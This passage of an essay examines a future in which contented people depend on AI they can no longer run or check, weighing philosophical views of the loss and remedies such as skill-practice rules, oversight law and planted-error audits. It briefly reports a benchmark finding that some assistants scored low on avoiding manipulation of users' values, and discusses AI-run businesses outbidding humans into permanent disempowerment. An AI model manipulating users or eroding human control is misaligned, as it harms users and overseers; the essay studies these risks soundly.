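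According to the same page, a classical utilitarian might consider a future dystopian even if people always lived as well as the most privileged do today, because much more happiness was possible. A hedonist could therefore approve of Mira's life and still consider the future she lives in a disaster. Someone who gives less weight to unrealised happiness might think her life lacks something important but still consider her world a perfectly acceptable outcome.

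The size of the loss depends heavily on how long it lasts. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that Earth could support about $10^{16}$ future lives, based on a billion people at a time for another billion years. Suppose a life in Mira's world is worth nine tenths of what it could have been. If her world lasts a thousand years, about ten billion people live in it, and the total loss equals a billion lives. If it lasts as long as Earth stays habitable, the loss is a million times greater, though each life is just as pleasant. Neither case would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which requires a loss to be both permanent and severe, because people would still have nine tenths of the possible value.

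This arithmetic assumes that value adds up across lives, including the lives of people who may never exist, and many philosophers reject that assumption. The size of the loss also depends on how good a future the person calculating it imagines. *Democratising Risk* asks how researchers can avoid building their own assumptions into analyses that affect people who don't share their values. That problem is especially serious here because the scenario counts as a catastrophe only when compared with a better future that nobody has seen.

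Bostrom also defines "humanity" as intelligent life that began on Earth, not just the human species. If AI systems were conscious and lived wonderful lives, civilisation might fulfil its potential even if people like Mira took no part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a condition specifically about people, who must permanently lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Doing less of the work, or not understanding every part of the infrastructure, would not meet that condition.

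It is less clear what permanence means when people could recover their skills but never try. The contentment that makes their lives good also makes them less likely to try, so their dependence is more likely to last. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that societies learn from mistakes partly because people see how bad things have become and want something better. Mira and her neighbours see nothing bad. If they were miserable, they might at least campaign to reopen the medical schools.

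It can even change whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) described the worst kind of harm as killing people or radically reducing their potential to live the life they aspire to. By that standard, the harm to Mira's world could disappear as soon as people stopped aspiring to anything else. The later definition avoids this by referring to desirable development, but then someone has to decide what is desirable.

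Since nobody knows for certain which future would be best, Bostrom suggests preserving the ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity one wish. People could still wish for a future that looked ideal but turned out to be deeply flawed. This seems a stronger argument against the fadeout scenario than any judgement about Mira's happiness, because it doesn't depend on knowing which theory of well-being is right. An AI system might steer better than people do, but if nobody could judge whether the future it was steering towards was worthwhile, trusting it would carry much the same risk as making the wish.

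### Contented people in systems they cannot check

Even someone who cares only about pleasure has reason to worry about Mira, because her pleasure depends on systems that nobody in her world can run, repair or check. Ord compares people who have lost control of their future to chimpanzees, which are intelligent but whose fate depends on humans. Some chimpanzees live comfortably in sanctuaries, but that comfort depends on donors and governments they know nothing about.

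Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's permanent loss of influence could end in human extinction, if AI-run businesses outbid people for the resources humans need to live. Mira could be perfectly happy until the outbidding began, and by then she would have little power to stop it.

Reliability also has to be extremely high to protect people for long. If her world had a one in a thousand chance each year of a failure that nobody could fix, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 37 percent. If people could instead repair nine out of ten of those failures, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a failure that looks very unlikely in any one lifetime can become likely over many.

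People also cause failures. Human leaders have come close to nuclear war, and an engineer who overrides a safe system can make it dangerous. If human involvement caused more disasters than it prevented, dependence would be safer. The case for keeping people who can notice a serious fault and take over in an emergency is therefore much stronger than the case for having people run everything day to day.

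It doesn't require everyone to be competent either. A few thousand good engineers, doctors and auditors might be enough to protect the rest, and Mira could go on singing. She would depend on those people as well as on the machines, and would need some way to know they were doing their job. But someone concerned only with safety might drop most of their objection to her way of life.

### The case for Mira's world

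Mira's defenders could point out that most people in history had far less control over their lives than she does. A Russian landowner in 1800 could sell a serf. For most of history, close to half of all children died before they grew up, and nearly all women lived under laws they had no part in making. Even today, a hospital cleaner has almost no influence over the economy or the state. If lacking such influence makes a life a catastrophe, most lives have been catastrophes. Mira's world would take real power only from the small minority who ever had it, and would give everyone else far more security and free time than a serf had.

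People may also dislike her world for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* suggests that almost any utopia sounds dull, because it has little conflict, and alien, because it differs so much from the present. It examines *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society of contented people, with this in mind. A serf might have found a description of modern office life just as repellent.

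The online essay *A gentle apocalypse* takes the defence much further. In its scenario, people enjoy their AI companions so much that they stop having children and happily die out, leaving AI to carry on their values as a child would. The essay asks whether that would be so bad. One commenter replied that by this logic no genocide in history mattered, since there were always children to carry on. Mira's defenders don't need to go this far, because people in her world survive and can go on enjoying their lives.

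Their strongest point is that Mira endorses her life. Perhaps she has heard the objections and still prefers the choir. Telling her she is wrong about what is good for her sounds like something a colonial official or an overbearing parent would do.

Mira is far more comfortable than a serf, but her descendants may have less chance of changing their situation. A serf had almost no say in government, but he knew how to farm, his family relied on him, and his lord needed his labour. If enough serfs refused to work, the lord was in trouble. Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, and many descendants of serfs became doctors, engineers and politicians. Few people would think serfdom acceptable if it had been certain to last forever, even if the landowners had fed everyone well.

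Freedom from toil is a real gain, and a critic of the fadeout scenario can accept this. But people could stop doing dangerous or boring work and still control their institutions. Mira's comfort is a reason to prefer her world to a life of drudgery, but not to an equally comfortable world where people remain in charge, unless competition makes that world impossible to sustain.

*When Autonomy Breaks* answers the appeal to Mira's endorsement with the case of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed that some slaves were content and that this justified keeping them enslaved. Krook argues that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. The example shows that contentment can't excuse every arrangement, but slavery was wrong partly because one person owned another, and nobody owns Mira. Krook's claim about compensation is also too strong, since many people would give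 up some say in how their country runs to save a child from leukaemia.

Judging a life is different from interfering with it, and the charge of paternalism confuses the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold a demanding view of what makes a life good and still oppose all interference with how people live. For example, a friend can think that Mira is missing something and still leave her alone.

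Mira's endorsement also can't settle what people should do now, because their choices will help determine what she endorses. She will probably learn to like a world with nothing difficult left to do if they give her one, but she may also learn to like one where they keep medical schools open and expect her to study. Both choices would shape her preferences, though the second would leave her more able to change her mind.

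But keeping that choice open for Mira could leave people alive today worse off, such as the patients student surgeons would have to practise on, and those people have preferences too.

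## What could keep people skilled and in charge

How hard it would be to keep Mira's options open depends on where in the chain society steps in. Most of the evidence comes from models and short experiments, because hardly anyone has tried these remedies with AI for long.

### Capping how good AI advice can be

Acemoglu and colleagues would limit the accuracy of AI's advice. In their model, moderately accurate advice leaves people better off overall, but past a certain accuracy the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. The MIT Stone Center describes the resulting policy in two phases. A temporary moratorium on agentic AI would let people rebuild shared knowledge past the tipping point below which it keeps shrinking. A permanent cap would then hold the AI's accuracy at the level that serves people best.

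Nobody knows where that level is, or whether shared knowledge has a tipping point at all, because nobody has measured how strongly learning responds to incentives. The harm a cap could do is easier to see. A woman with a rare disease might get a wrong diagnosis because the developer had to limit its system's accuracy to keep other people studying medicine. Anyone with an uncapped model on their own computer could ignore the rule.

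*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the proposal politically infeasible and argues for better pooling of validated human knowledge instead. Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives this some support, since better pooling makes people in the model better off however accurate the AI is. Running public forums and open archives also costs less than a moratorium. But the protection grows slowly as more people share what they know, so pooling alone may not keep up with AI that improves quickly.

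### Making delegation less automatic

Huang and Vishnoi use their equations to study three ways of weakening the tendency to delegate to AI. People might cut back on AI twice as fast whenever it does worse than they do. Delegating might become less convenient, for example because of an added step before the AI answers. Or a teacher might penalise AI-written work when they discover it. Each change lets more people keep their skill, including some who start out less skilled or more reliant on AI.

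In the equations, only the extra cost still works when the AI is nearly perfect. People can't react to failures if the AI never fails, and the teacher's penalty in the model depends on the size of the AI's errors, so a flawless answer carries no penalty even when the teacher knows it came from the AI. An extra cost of 0.04, on the model's scale of squared error, makes a perfect AI only as tempting as an AI of skill 0.8. With the decay strength of 2, someone with a skill of 0.8 could then keep that skill while delegating up to about 11 percent of the work, rather than none. The drawback is that the person does some work by hand that the machine would have done better.

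A chatbot can add such a step by giving hints or asking for an attempt first. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial did not harm exam scores. Trattner describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people recommended exercises with an AI's help. They did better on their own immediately afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative than if it had only justified its choice. In another experiment, by Liao and Sundar (2026), people trusted a misleading assistant less when its interface let them check its claims, whether checking was required or optional. Neither experiment tested what people could do weeks later.

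Trattner proposes a trial to test how AI help affects people's skill at fact-checking. People would practise with an AI that gives its verdict at once, with an AI that shows the evidence and asks for their judgement before giving the same verdict, or with no AI. A fourth group would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI groups with the people who practised alone would show how much learning the AI had displaced, and comparing them with the fourth group would show whether they had learned anything. In an earlier study that Trattner uses as an illustration, the difference between two interfaces after a delay was too uncertain to favour either.

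Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) show in *Brainrot* that a chatbot's manner is easy to change. They told DeepSeek V3.2 to balance the user's requests against protecting the user's cognitive abilities, and to ask questions instead of giving long answers. Without this instruction, the model responded to a recipe request with a long answer straight away. With it, the model asked questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried this on three toy examples and did not test whether anyone learned more.

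They doubt that gentle prompts would help people who already rely heavily on AI, and suggest enforced time limits for the most vulnerable, such as teenagers who use it a lot. Companies already cut off free users who reach a limit, but they do so for financial reasons. China has announced rules for human-like AI services that include time quotas and reminders. These rules are about mental health, and it is unclear how widely they apply.

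### What developers ask of their models

Developers could also train models to care whether users stay capable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson. The situation changes if the person has said they want to get better at programming, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them.

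This standard respects people's choices, but it is a weak defence against the fadeout scenario. The tax adviser might reflect carefully and still endorse handing over each letter, because each one saves her an hour. The harm comes from handing over many letters, and part of it falls on trainees who are not part of the conversation. Mira would probably endorse all of her reliance on AI.

OpenAI's stated policy is more ambitious. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the company's guidance for its models around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". A model that took this literally would sometimes have to teach people who only wanted an answer, which could conflict with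 the spec's foundation, faithfulness to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

Neither company says its models fully live up to its document. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always reflect the constitution's ideals. A Chinese news report based on Reuters, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), says OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new spec and the company is exploring new training methods.

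The closest thing to an independent test is HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, before both documents. It uses language models to write realistic requests and grade AI assistants' replies. Replies score well if, for instance, they encourage learning or leave important decisions to the user. The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. The benchmark grades only the assistants' replies, so even a perfect score would not show that users stay skilled.

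### Keeping skills in use

Aviation has the most experience of making people practise what a machine normally does. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two notices encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. The notices are only recommendations, but since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to handle stalls and unreliable airspeed readings by hand. Airlines pay for the simulator time and pass some of the cost on to passengers. But rules about manual flying may not cover the skill that most needs practice, which for the 747 pilots was navigation.

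Park and colleagues simulated a similar rule that requires people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. The table shows the skill people end up with when AI performs at 90 percent of expert level. It also shows where skill would settle in Huang and Vishnoi's equation if people did only the required share themselves, for fast forgetting (a decay strength of 2) and slow forgetting (0.1).

| Share of tasks done without AI | Park and colleagues' simulation | Huang and Vishnoi, fast forgetting | Huang and Vishnoi, slow forgetting |
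|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20 percent rule, roughly one day a week without AI, because in their simulation it leaves people with 92 percent more skill than having no rule. But people who follow it still lose more than 60 percent of their skill, compared with 80 percent without the rule. Their skill falls from about 0.8 to well below 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient and that only the 40 percent rule reaches.

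The other two columns suggest that one day a week could be plenty for a skill that fades slowly but nearly useless for one that fades fast. A hospital or law firm could find out how fast its staff's skills fade by testing them without AI every few months. Starting early would be wise, because in Krakauer's model partial limits on AI have little effect once people have become dependent on it.

Breakdowns also force people to practise. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people whose AI is unavailable a quarter of the time end up with a skill of 0.35, compared with 0.13 if it never fails. Random outages in a hospital would be dangerous, so Park and colleagues suggest planned "fire drills" modelled on military training with degraded equipment. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, because an enemy might jam or hack satellite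 navigation. A few hours of lessons don't make an expert navigator, but they preserve some knowledge of the subject and give someone a reason to keep teaching it.

### Keeping decisions with people

Practice keeps people able to make decisions, but only law or custom can ensure that they are consulted. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to override or stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features: with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028,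 depending on the system.

The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. But it doesn't require overseers to keep doing the task themselves, so a recruiter could approve an AI's shortlists for ten years without ever assessing applications unaided. She would still meet the requirement while slowly losing the judgement she needs to tell whether a shortlist is good.

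Regulators could plant errors to check whether overseers are really judging the AI's work. Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An employer could similarly mix a few bad shortlists in with the AI's real ones and see whether the overseers catch them. This would take some of the overseers' time, but it would also give them a reason to look closely, since any shortlist might be a test.

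In November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight and independent checks. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Agreements like these could stop a government from formally handing over authority to AI, but they would do little to stop an official from approving whatever the system recommends.

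Few remedies deal directly with purpose. The job guarantee in Marienthal shows that a government can pay to give people some of what work provides. Laws that reserve decisions for people could do the same for a smaller number, because an overseer whose veto sometimes changes the outcome is needed more than one who always agrees.

### Training the next generation

In Ide's model, juniors can't pay the best experts to train them, so someone else would have to. In the US, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, already pays hospitals billions of dollars a year towards training new specialist doctors. Governments could fund apprenticeships in law, accounting or engineering in the same way.

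A subsidy for hiring juniors would address the problem Ide describes only if it led the best experts to take on more juniors than they otherwise would. A flat subsidy would do nothing to place juniors with better experts, so officials would need some way to identify the best ones. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, though clients might also wait longer while a trainee drafts what an AI could produce in a minute. Researchers have not yet tested such a subsidy as a remedy for automation.

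A cheaper option is for schools and professional bodies to keep examining people without AI, as schools kept testing mental arithmetic after calculators arrived. But exams don't guarantee practice. The Chinese students knew closed-book exams were coming, and many of them apparently still had AI do their homework. More frequent tests might work better, especially if teachers used the results to find out who had stopped practising.

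### Why AI researchers rarely study deskilling

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for different kinds of risk. Of about 18,000 papers published in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, and none with deskilling. Technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, also covered dangers such as hate speech, false information and cyberattacks far more than these risks.

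They offer five explanations. Companies deal first with what the law requires. They also have a commercial reason to make their products accurate and inoffensive, but none to encourage people to use them less. Lost skill takes months to show, so it is harder to identify than a single abusive answer. Researchers who need to publish prefer problems where progress is quick. Universities tend to follow industry's choice of topics, because industry has the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

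These explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say the explanations rest heavily on their own perception. Their count also has limits, because a keyword search can miss relevant work and some of the best-known studies appeared elsewhere, such as the Turkish trial in a general science journal and the Polish colonoscopy study in a medical one. Still, the count shows that people who design and train AI models seldom publish on how to keep users skilled, though they are in the best position to run large trials of chatbots that teach.

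### What it costs to hold back

All these remedies reduce output now, while much of their benefit comes later and goes to other people. Suppose one of ten competing tax firms in a city bans AI on Fridays. Park and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about 20 percent on such a day, or 4 percent of the week's output. The firm's advisers may be better than their rivals in five years, but clients can move to a cheaper firm this year.

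A day without AI also means more lost output as AI improves. If AI triples an adviser's output, a Friday without it loses two thirds of a day's work, or about 13 percent of the week's. The pressure to drop the rule would therefore be greatest when people were most at risk of becoming dependent. Chatbot companies face the same problem, since a user who finds a hint annoying can get the full answer from a competitor.

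A rule that applied to all ten firms would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Clients would still pay more, and some might hire a firm abroad. Aviation avoids much of this problem because airlines must meet a country's safety standards to fly there. A crash also makes lost skill hard to ignore, while bad tax advice may go unnoticed for years.

Firms have some reason of their own to keep staff who can catch an AI's mistakes, especially if a court would hold the firm responsible for them. That reason weakens as mistakes become rarer. If the AI were nearly perfect, skilled people would mostly be insurance against a rare failure and a way for society to keep a real say in how things run. Fire brigades are similar insurance, and most towns can rely on one because they fund it through taxes rather than voluntary contributions.
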